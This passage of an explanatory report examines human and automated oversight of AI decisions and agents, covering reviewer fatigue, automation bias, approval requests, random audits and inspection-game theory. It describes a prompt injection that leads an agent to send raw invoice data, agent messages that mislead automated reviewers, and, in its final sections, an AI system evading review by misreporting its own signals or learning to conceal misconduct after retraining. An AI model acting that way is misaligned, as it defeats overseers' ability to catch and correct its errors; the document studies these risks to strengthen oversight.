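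The prevalence effect probably harms random audits most. In the running example, one in five decisions selected by risk score is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 in a random audit. Reviewers who know they are doing an audit will expect to find nothing, and if this makes them miss more errors, the estimated error rate will be too low. To avoid this, the operator can mix the audit cases into the ordinary queue without marking them. In a queue of 500 random cases and 1,500 high-scoring ones, about 15% of the decisions are wrong, so reviewers have a reason to stay alert throughout.

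### When the system's advice gets worse

Reviewers who see the system's answer may adopt its mistakes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. But they had edited its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

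The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten recommendations to 58% in the last, where all ten were wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, they followed the bad advice 42% of the time. After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians reported on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed them.

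Half of the physicians had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. Psychologists recommend this step because it makes people examine the case themselves, but it didn't improve overall accuracy. In the last block, physicians who had answered first were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice immediately. Their initial answers hadn't become significantly less accurate during the session, so many of them had the right answer and gave it up. The physicians' confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before the AI.

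While the AI was 90% reliable, the physicians did worse than they would have by always following it. Once it deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it. The results may not carry over to ordinary practice, because 18 of the participants were final-year students and because participants knew only each patient's age group and sex and where on the body the sound was recorded. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an additional sign of malfunction, so it's unclear how much of the final drop came from the bad advice alone.

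Wrong suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, but less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Selecting cases by the system's confidence may send reviewers the ones where its advice does the most harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not. For decisions such as whether a post breaks the rules, the operator could hide the software's verdict from the reviewer and send the case to a second reviewer if the two disagree. Hiding the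 verdict goes further than the step that failed with the physicians, who saw the AI's answer before they gave their final one.

### Better evidence about what an agent is doing

A person who approves an agent's actions can't avoid seeing what it proposes, but can get independent evidence about the proposal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't tell from the request that they should refuse it.

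Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. Groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
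| The same facts, with the earlier steps linked to the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version shows the reviewer that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the action would send them to the auditor. This information comes from a separate monitor that records the agent's actions, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% range for that difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

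The fuller evidence also takes longer to read. In an hour, a reviewer could read about 220 short descriptions or 108 summaries of consequences. If one request in five is unsafe, that reviewer would stop about 20 unsafe actions with the short descriptions and 16 with the summaries. The short descriptions could therefore be better for a long queue of minor risks. The summaries are probably worth the extra time for a few actions that always need a person's approval, because missing an unsafe one would do serious harm.

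Many approval requests don't explain what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, they had seen a command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain dangerous code that the request doesn't show.

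Reviewers also have to know what to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They missed hidden defects while feeling confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

Even an automated reviewer can do worse with more information if it comes from the agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company hides the agent's messages and tool results from the automated reviewer. In tests, showing them made the reviewer less accurate. A persuasive message might claim, for instance, that the user had already given permission. Human reviewers may also do better if they see the record of an agent's actions before reading its explanation.

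### Larger units, test cases and breaks

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue from frequent requests a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants people to review only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

Reducing the number of requests doesn't always improve decisions. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on each action individually. The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Assignment to the groups wasn't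 fully random, because Yan recruited some of this group later.

Combining related actions into one larger review may help more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, recommends that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about larger units, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers. A better test would be to hide the same dangerous step in a plan for half the users and in a single request for the other half. Reviewing finished work in batches is suitable only for changes that someone can still undo.

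Seeded test cases let an operator measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, their recall for errors of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%. The operator can multiply the reviewers' recall by the selection rule's recall to estimate what share of errors the whole process stops. The estimate will be too high if the seeded errors are easier to recognize than real ones. Using seeded cases in blocking review requires a safeguard like the one in Anthropic's trial, so that approving a seeded case does no harm.

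There is less evidence that seeded cases make reviewers more accurate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers among the images didn't improve detection more than screening each image twice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven earlier attempts to reduce the prevalence effect. Making people answer more slowly or search in pairs didn't help. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also produced more false alarms. The DiagnosUs experiment supports this finding. An operator that seeds cases to improve accuracy should therefore use many of them and tell reviewers the right answers afterward.

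Breaks and shorter shifts make sense if accuracy falls as people tire, but none of these studies tested a limit on shifts. In Anthropic's trial, a break after every few requests might have kept the testers near their early rate, but that rate was only 17%. An operator can compare its reviewers' results on seeded cases from hour to hour to find out when they start to miss more. The seeded cases should have clear answers, because people often disagree about what is risky. When reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* rated 125 agent actions, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

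### An automated first reviewer

An automated reviewer can filter out most of the harmless cases, so that errors make up a larger share of what people review. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. If an agent system took a million actions a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, a reviewer with those error rates would block 830 dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones. About one in six of the blocked actions would then be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions.

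The other 170 dangerous actions would go ahead without a person seeing them. That number is uncertain, because a sample of 52 is consistent with a miss rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company warned that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of critical systems. Anthropic has since improved the reviewer, but the later trial compared it with typical users, who rarely review carefully.

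Outside researchers found the same weakness in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). They gave the agents routine tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove outdated files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files as well, and the automated reviewer approved. Across the tasks, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that fell outside the intended limits, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%.

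These rates are far higher than the 11% in Anthropic's trial because the actions weren't obviously dangerous. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had found. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't consistently help. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of the forbidden actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions.

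Users know whose files they want to delete, but an automated reviewer can only guess. Asking users to state such limits before the work begins may therefore use their attention better than asking them to approve each command. The operator still has to audit a random sample of the actions the automated reviewer approves, because a model used for checking may miss the same problems as the agent.

### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill to do it

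Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will grow because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which a person who supervises a capable machine practices the work less and follows the details less closely, but has to take over in the rare and difficult cases. AI agents make this worse by working faster than people can read. Newcomers may never learn the work well enough to notice when an agent does it badly.

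They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve an agent's actions after a quick look. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training will favor confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve. Users then have even less reason to look closely, and developers learn less from the approvals about whether the work was right.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on critical thinking, accounts from programmers who find supervision tedious, and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a single session went on, but their attention might have recovered after a night's sleep. The physicians' unassisted accuracy held steady over 40 cases while their confidence fell. However, one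 session is too short to test whether skills fade over months.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because users judge the results a search engine returns but have to authorize an agent's actions while a long plan is already under way. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but say these aren't enough because people have to stay attentive and skilled to use them. Their proposals include having people record a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, a step that didn't help the physicians.

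Long-term results from working reviewers could count against their argument. A company could randomly assign some reviewers to supervise agents full time and others to spend part of each week doing the same work without AI. After six months, it could give both groups the same seeded errors when they were rested. If the full-time supervisors caught as many as the others, and as many as they had at the start, that would cast doubt on the claim that supervision erodes skill. If they caught fewer, the company would know how much regular practice helps. To test for the feedback loop, it could check whether an agent's summaries became more confident or easier to skim after training on quick approvals.

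## People who learn the selection rule, and how random audits limit them

Someone who knows the selection rule can get away with a violation by keeping the case from reaching a reviewer. A fixed, known threshold makes this easy. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 to the government, so people with cash to hide split it into smaller deposits. Traders who manipulate prices spread their orders over several sessions so that no single day stands out. On social media, users write "unalive" instead of "kill" to get past word filters.

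Fraudsters can also change when they act. In a pump-and-dump scheme, they drive up the price of a small company's shares and then sell. FINRA reports that suspected schemes have become less common at the time of a company's first public share offering and more common months later. It doesn't say why, but a rule that covered only the first weeks of trading would now miss more of them.

Keeping the threshold secret helps only for a while. Suppose a bank holds every payment above some amount between $0 and $12,800, and a fraudster can tell whether a payment was held. She tries $6,400, then $3,200 or $9,600 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. After seven payments she knows the threshold to within $100.

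The bank may notice extra payments just below its $10,000 review threshold. If it normally sees about 2,500 payments a day between $9,000 and $10,000 and now sees 4,000, perhaps 1,500 of them were sized to avoid review. But it can't tell which 1,500, and if it lowers the threshold to $9,000, the fraudsters can move to $8,900. If the bank instead gives every payment some chance of review, fraudsters can't pick an amount that is certain to escape it.

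### When a violation stops paying

The theory of inspection games deals with how large that chance has to be. It studies situations in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would gain by breaking a rule. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to many other kinds of inspection, according to the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995).

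Suppose a violator gains *g* if nobody catches the violation and loses *L* if somebody does. People review a share *q* of cases, chosen at random, and recognize a violation with probability *d*. The chance of getting caught is then *q* × *d*, and the violator can expect an average of

(1 − *qd*) × *g* − *qd* × *L* = *g* − *qd* × (*g* + *L*)

This is zero or less, so the violation doesn't pay, when

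*qd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If violators gain 1 when they go undetected and lose 99 when caught, deterring them takes at least a 1% chance of getting caught. Reviewers who recognize half of the violations they check have to check 2% of cases to reach that. If they recognize only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, they have to check about 7.4%.

Both shares far exceed the budget in the running example, where people can review only 2,000 of a million decisions a day. Reviewing 2% would take 20,000 reviews, and 7.4% would take about 73,500. If people chose all 2,000 at random and recognized half the violations they reviewed, a violator would face a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting caught, and a violation would be worth the risk unless the loss was at least 999 times the gain. A random audit of so few decisions is a weak deterrent on its own. To strengthen it, the operator can raise the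 loss, improve the reviewers' accuracy or give more reviews to the cases where a violator has most to gain.

### Why the best plan mixes chance with targeting

Suppose an agency pays claims of three sizes. A fraudster who makes a false claim keeps the money if nobody catches it, and otherwise gets nothing and pays a $20,000 fine. Reviewers recognize half of the false claims they see. The formula gives the share of each group that people have to review:

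| Size of claim | Number of claims | Chance of getting caught needed | Share to review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 995 |
| $1,000 | 9,000 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 857 |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 40% | 400 |

About 2,250 reviews are enough to make every false claim unprofitable. If the agency reviewed the same share of all claims regardless of amount, it would have to review 40% of them, or 44,000 claims. If it reviewed every claim of $1,000 or more and no others, it would need 10,000 reviews, and anyone could still make false $100 claims without risk.

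Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out a general version of this plan. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for which applicants must report less than $2,000 in countable assets. Their model allows the agency to tolerate some lying when audits are expensive. If *u* is the average profit that it leaves to the most attractive lie, the chance of an audit for each kind of claim is

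(payment − *u*) / penalty

where the penalty includes repaying the money. With *u* = 0, this gives the middle column of the table, for example $5,000 / $25,000 = 20%. With *u* = $100, the agency can stop reviewing the $100 claims and needs only about 1,160 reviews, roughly half as many. But anyone willing to lie can then collect $100 safely, and 10,000 people doing so would cost the agency $1 million.

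In the plans that Das and colleagues recommend, all the lies worth auditing bring liars almost the same profit. If the agency audited $1,000 claims too lightly, liars would move to those, and some of the audits of $5,000 claims would be wasted. Das and colleagues also found that, under the model's assumptions, the agency would gain nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing each round of claims instead of fixing them in advance.

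In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll has to pay the toll and a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the maximum fee, evasion no longer saves drivers money on average if the state catches at least 4.8% of evaders ($5 / $105). China fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. If that turnover counts as the gain, the authorities would have to catch between 10% and 20% of such exports to make them unprofitable, depending on the size of the fine.

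The agency also has to decide how thoroughly to check each case. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyzes an inspector who divides effort between two parties. Suppose the inspector has ten hours, and a ten-hour inspection catches 80% of violations. If a five-hour inspection catches only 20%, the inspector should spend all ten hours on one party chosen at random, because a violation by either party then has a 40% chance of being caught. If a five-hour inspection catches 60%, the inspector should spend five hours on each. Checking every case briefly is therefore a poor use of time when finding violations takes a long investigation.

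Computer scientists study similar problems as security games, in which a defender assigns patrols or inspections to deter attackers, and audit games, in which the defender also chooses a punishment. In *Audit Games* (2013), the defender sets a probability of auditing each target, and the adversary then attacks the target that suits him best. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) accounts for inspectors who lack the expertise or authority to audit certain targets. A platform with few reviewers in some languages faces this restriction. If its Burmese-speaking reviewers can check 400 of 20,000 Burmese posts a day, those posts can have at most a 2% chance of review on average. Violators who write in Burmese can exploit this until the platform hires more Burmese-speaking reviewers.

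### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

An operator that decides afresh each day whether to review will keep stopping and restarting. Suppose a review costs $5, catching a violation saves $500, and reviewers recognize half of the violations they review. A random review then pays for itself only when at least 2% of cases are violations. Once reviews have deterred nearly everyone, they look like a waste of money, so the operator stops until violations return. *Inspection and crime prevention (2013)* explains that such a game has no stable outcome in which the inspector always or never inspects. In equilibrium both sides act partly at random, so some violations continue.

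The inspector can do better by announcing the probability of inspection and sticking to it. Michael Maschler analyzed this idea in the 1960s, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends it to repeated violations. The inspector uses the same probability as before, at which violating and complying are worth the same to the other side. But because the inspector has committed to inspecting, it no longer needs some violations to occur to justify inspections, so the other side can comply all the time. In practice, the announced probability should be slightly above the break-even point, so that complying is strictly better. Random audits may find few violations because they deter them, so an operator that cuts its audits for finding so few may see violations rise.

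The operator announces only the probability of review. People who know beforehand which of their cases will be reviewed will comply in those and violate in the others. The operator should therefore decide at random whether to review each case only after the person has submitted it. Maschler imagined a roulette wheel whose odds the other side could verify. An operator today could deposit its random numbers with an outside auditor in advance and publish them once the reviews are over.

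The operator should also hide how much of its budget is left. Dresher, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use on a longer series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In von Stengel's version with announced probabilities, the other side can count the inspections, so it complies while any remain and violates once they run out.

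If an inspector has one inspection for the year, it always exposes any violation committed that month, and the penalty is 99 times the gain from a violation, the best schedule depends on whether the other side can see the inspection happen. If they can, von Stengel's formula gives each of the first 11 months a 1-in-111 chance of inspection and otherwise saves the inspection for December. This still leaves a 10% chance that the inspector uses it early and the rest of the year is unguarded. If they can't see whether the inspection has happened, the inspector can pick a month at random. Every month then has a 1-in-12 chance of inspection, far above the 1% needed to make violations unprofitable. Similarly, if people can see that a review team has finished its daily quota at three in the afternoon, they have an incentive to commit violations later that day.

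### Evidence from tax audits

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark with more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

People evaded little tax on income that employers, banks or others also reported, but evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayers reported. This fits the inspection game, because if software compares every return with an employer's report, *q* is close to 100% for wages and lying about them is pointless. Both the earlier audits and the letters significantly raised the income that only taxpayers reported, but neither changed the income that others also reported. Higher tax rates, which make evasion more profitable,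 increased evasion slightly.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a higher risk of an audit, but it doesn't show that they weigh gains and losses as precisely as the formula assumes. It also suggests that a shop that can match refund requests against a courier's delivery records may not need people to review most of them, and can save its reviewers for claims that only the customer can confirm.

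In the United States, the IRS also uses its random audits to train the scores that select other returns. *Tax Administration* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes a score called the discriminant function, or DIF. It ranks returns by how likely an audit is to find errors and change the tax. The National Research Program, which carries out the random audits, began with about 47,000 returns for 2001, according to GAO's *Tax Administration*.

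The program now combines random and targeted selection in its own sample. GAO's *Tax Gap* describes a redesign in which AI models group returns by their risk and by how much an audit might reveal about new kinds of underreporting. The IRS then draws 1,500 returns at random from within these groups, so that every return has some chance of selection. It adds 2,500 for which the models predict a large change in tax. The smaller sample makes the estimates less certain. It includes fewer than 500 returns a year that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, down from more than 2,500. With a fifth as many returns, the margin of error for that group would more than double if the sampling were otherwise the same.

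The program also provides a rough estimate of *d*. According to GAO, auditors' findings imply that individuals underreport about $145 billion of tax a year, but the IRS estimates the true figure at $278 billion after adjusting for what auditors miss. By that estimate, even thorough audits find about 52% of underreported tax. The adjustment is uncertain, and GAO criticized the IRS for not analyzing why auditors miss so much.

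### Finding out who is reviewed too often

A risk score can send one group's cases to review more often than that group's errors justify. In a review of IRS audit selection, GAO found that some risk scores differed by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. GAO warned that these scores could skew the selection.

Random audits can reveal bias in how a score selects returns. Suppose a score selects 3% of men's returns and 1% of women's for audit, and half the audits in each group find an error. The score seems fair from those audits alone, but if random audits find errors in 5% of returns in both groups, a man who makes a mistake is three times as likely to be audited for it as a woman who makes one. GAO points out that the IRS can't make this comparison directly for race or ethnicity because it doesn't collect that information.

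The choice of goal also affects who gets audited. The IRS has mainly judged its selection by the no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing to correct. Suppose 90 of 100 audits of low-income workers find an error of $300 each, while 40 of 100 audits of business owners find an error of $20,000 each. The audits of workers look much better by the no-change rate, but they recover only $27,000, while the audits of business owners recover $800,000. GAO reports that the IRS was testing a new model and judging it by the revenue recovered, which depends on both how common errors are and how large they are.

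Old scores can also lead auditors away from better cases. Tax Notes reported a finding that the IRS division for small businesses and self-employed people chose most of its audits by DIF, although returns of another kind had proved more productive in special projects. Some newer IRS models look for unusual relationships between the lines of current returns instead of learning from past audits, so they don't copy past auditors' habits. But they also can't learn from audit results which unusual returns are wrong. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), recommends using those results as well. TIGTA also found that the IRS had no process for showing whether the new models did better than the old methods.

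### Where the inspection game's assumptions fail

The formula assumes that violators know the odds, although most people can only guess them. The Danish letters worked by changing people's beliefs about the risk of an audit, so an announcement that lowers their estimate of the risk can reduce deterrence. If people think the chance of review is 5% and the operator publishes the true figure of 0.2%, some will conclude that they can safely break the rule. Publishing the odds helps when they are high enough to deter, or when people underestimate them.

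Many people don't weigh the risk of being caught when deciding whether to break a rule. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) distinguishes countries that would comply with a treaty anyway, countries that would violate it regardless, and "Deterrables", which comply only if they fear detection. Suppose a platform has 9,000 users who would never break a rule, 100 who always will and 900 who can be deterred. If each user posts once a day, random review with a 1% chance of catching a violation could prevent 900 violations a day while catching only about one of the other 100. If the 900 could not be deterred either, the same reviews would catch about ten of the day's 1,000 violations and deter none. The paper also identifies conditions in which it is best not to verify at all. An operator can estimate the share of deterrable users by announcing higher review rates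 to a random group, as the Danish authority did with its letters. Deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes or software faults.

The operator also has to apply the penalties. If it imposes the loss of 99 on only half the violators it catches and just takes back the gain from the others, the share of cases it must review rises from 2% to almost 4%. If it only ever takes back the gain, *L* is zero, and violations are profitable unless reviewers catch every one. Many online fraudsters are nearly in that position, because they can abandon a blocked account and open another under a false name. It is also unclear what an AI system that broke a rule could lose.

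In the model of Das and colleagues, a higher penalty never makes the agency worse off. *Audit Games*, however, includes the harm done by punishing, such as the fear it creates. Reviewers' mistakes are another reason to be cautious about high penalties. If people reviewed 2% of a million honest decisions each day and wrongly judged 3% of the reviewed decisions to be violations, they would penalize 600 innocent people a day. A penalty 99 times as large as the gain from a violation would be hard to defend without a good appeals process.

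A small random audit can deter persistent violators if getting caught once exposes them to punishment for all their past violations. Suppose each violation gains 1, the chance of getting caught is 0.1%, and a caught violator loses that gain and incurs a penalty of 99. Each violation then brings an average profit of 0.9, so the violator has no reason to stop. But suppose that whenever reviewers catch someone, they examine the person's whole history, take back every past gain and impose the penalty for every past violation. After nine successful violations, a tenth puts 999 at risk, and its average profit falls to zero. To apply such penalties, the operator must keep good records and be able to link accounts that belong to the same person. Even then, a small random audit does little against someone who needs to succeed only once.

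### Secret rules and the public's claim to know them

Operators usually want to keep selection rules secret so that violators can't use them to avoid review. In the published report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), rows of asterisks replace part of the description of the model that selects individual tax returns. Yet a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to be open with the public about their use of AI, as far as practicable and lawful. Someone who faces months of questions from an auditor has good reason to ask why the software chose them.

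People have the strongest claim to know the rules they must obey. An applicant for Supplemental Security Income has to know about the $2,000 asset limit, even though some applicants will then falsely report $1,900. Honest applicants don't need to know which signals make the agency doubt such a report, and a list of those signals would mostly help people who want to lie. The distinction is less clear when the review itself is a burden. If reviews triggered by certain signals delay benefits for thousands of honest applicants, those applicants need enough information to challenge the delay.

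Secrecy can also hide bad rules. When GAO examined the IRS risk scores, they had not been updated in more than 20 years. GAO also found that the IRS had no documentation complete enough for one of its analysts to run or update the AI models behind the redesigned random sample. The IRS had already stopped using the old sampling method and had no plan for evaluating the new one. Secrecy had protected the agency from criticism as well as from tax evaders, and discovering these problems took investigators with inside access.

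Random selection makes much of this secrecy unnecessary. Violators can exploit a fixed threshold once they know it, but knowing that 40% of $5,000 claims go to review doesn't help them pick one that will escape it. An operator can publish the kinds of cases it reviews, the range of review rates for each, and how often reviews find errors in different groups. It can keep the detailed signals and individual draws secret but let an independent body inspect them. It shouldn't publish the exact rate for every combination of signals, because violators would look for the combination with the lowest rate. The operator also has to disclose when the rates are too low to deter anyone, which may be the most useful thing for the public to know.

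## When the automated decision-maker itself may exploit the rule

A fraudster outside a bank has to guess how the bank selects payments for review. An AI system that makes the bank's decisions can exploit the selection rule more easily, because it often writes the information the rule uses. The rule is vulnerable even if the system has no aims of its own, since an honest but overconfident system can keep its mistakes away from reviewers as effectively as a dishonest one.

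### Signals the system supplies about itself

Many rules send a case to a person when the system reports low confidence, explains its decision poorly or assigns the case to a sensitive category. Suppose a bank reviews only payments to new recipients, and an automated agent records whether each recipient is new or known. If the agent marks a new recipient as known, by mistake or deliberately, a $50,000 payment to that recipient goes unreviewed.

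A model's confidence can be a poor guide to its errors even without any deception. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), three small open models solved math problems and then judged their own solutions. One model got about 80 of 1,319 answers wrong. If people had reviewed the 66 answers (5%) in which it had least confidence, they would have found 21 of the errors. If a separate predictor, trained on the model's internal activity while it judged the answers, had chosen the 66 instead, they would have found 39.

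The predictor found more errors than the model's stated confidence did in all six combinations of model and problem set, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. But when Gulati and Wunder trained the predictor on one problem set and used it on the other, with somewhat different technical settings, it did worse than the model's own confidence in five of six cases. They don't claim that the predictor would withstand a system that tries to mislead it.

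Explanations have a similar weakness. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's written reasoning is the main sign of a problem.

### How many harmful decisions it takes before an audit draws one

A random audit doesn't depend on anything the system reports. If people review a share *q* of decisions, each harmful decision has a chance of 1 − *q* of escaping the draw. The chance that they draw at least one of *k* harmful decisions is therefore

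1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

In the running example, 2,000 random reviews a day cover 0.2% of a million decisions:

| Harmful decisions | Chance that the audit draws at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

If a system makes 1,000 harmful decisions a day, random audits will almost certainly select at least one for review within two days. If it makes ten a day, the chance of selecting one takes 150 days to reach 95%. These figures assume that the operator uses all 2,000 of its daily reviews for random audits. If it uses only 500, the system can make about 6,000 harmful decisions, rather than about 1,500, before the chance reaches 95%.

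Reviewers also have to recognize a harmful decision when an audit draws one. If they recognize 60% of them, *q* in the formula becomes 0.12%, and the system will make about 2,500 harmful decisions before reviewers have a 95% chance of catching one. They may also mistake a deliberate error for an ordinary one. Suppose ten of each day's 1,000 errors are deliberate. In 150 days, the audits will draw about 300 errors, about three of them deliberate, and each of those three may look like an honest mistake. Reviewers are more likely to notice the deliberate errors if they record what each error had in common with others, such as who gained from it.

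The formula assumes the operator draws decisions independently. If the operator draws whole sessions instead, *k* is the number of sessions that contain harm, so a session with 1,500 harmful decisions still has only a 0.2% chance of being opened. The operator can avoid this by drawing single decisions at random and opening the whole session around each one. Longer sessions then have a higher chance of review, and reviewers still see the sequence of steps.

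A random audit has only a 1-in-500 chance of selecting a single harmful act, and by then the harm has usually happened. For a 95% chance of selecting it, people would have to review 95% of all decisions. Random audits therefore suit repeated misconduct in which each act does limited harm. For a single grave act, such as deleting a company's backups, the operator needs to hold every action of that kind until a person has reviewed it. The trigger for that review should depend on what the action would do, because a trigger based on the agent's description has the same weakness as the recipient field.

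### What takes the place of a fine

The inspection game relies on a penalty, but a fine doesn't deter an AI system, which has no money to lose. A fine may persuade the company that runs the system to audit more, but the company still needs a way to change what the system does. It can retrain the system, withdraw it or roll it back to an earlier version.

These measures remove the cause of the harm, so they work even if the prospect of them doesn't change the system's behavior. The operator shouldn't count on the prospect of retraining to prevent the first violations. If 0.2% of decisions are audited at random and reviewers recognize every harmful one they see, a system makes an average of 500 harmful decisions up to and including the first one caught. If each costs $50, the operator loses about $25,000 before it can act, which it may be able to bear. If each costs $1 million, the operator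 can't rely on random audits.

Withdrawal also has to be practical. A bank that has no other way to process a million payments a day will hesitate to switch off its software over one confirmed case. Keeping an earlier version ready to run makes the threat of withdrawal credible, though rolling back helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

Retraining can make later evidence harder to interpret. In its review of earlier research, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) notes that penalties during training can teach a model to conceal misconduct instead of giving it up. If the operator retrains a model on the cases reviewers caught, a later clean result from the same kind of review may show only that the model has learned what those reviewers notice. It is safer to keep some types of audit out of training and use them to check whether the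 retraining worked.

### What copies change

A bank that catches one copy of a model making a harmful decision learns something about every copy, because they all run on the same trained network, whereas catching one employee stealing reveals little about the others. Suppose 1,000 copies each make two harmful decisions a year. A random audit of 0.2% of one copy's decisions has a 0.4% chance of including a harmful one, but the same audit across all copies has a 98% chance of including at least one of the 2,000. A supplier that pools confirmed cases from all its customers can therefore find a rare fault that each customer would probably miss alone.

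Copies can still behave differently when they have different instructions, tools or records to read. Evidence from a confirmed case is strongest for copies that work under similar conditions, so reviewers should begin with those.

An automated reviewer that runs on the same model as the system it checks, or on a similar one, may miss the mistakes that system makes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a day, and two automated reviewers each miss 10% of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, they both miss 1%, or 10 errors. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing, and 100 errors get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model that writes code and a reviewer from the same model family are close to the second case, particularly when the reviewer has no independent statement of what the code should do.

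### Measurements of shared errors

The clearest evidence that models overlook their own mistakes comes from a study of questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six small open models answer the questions and then judge whether proposed answers were correct. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted an average of 71% of the wrong ones.

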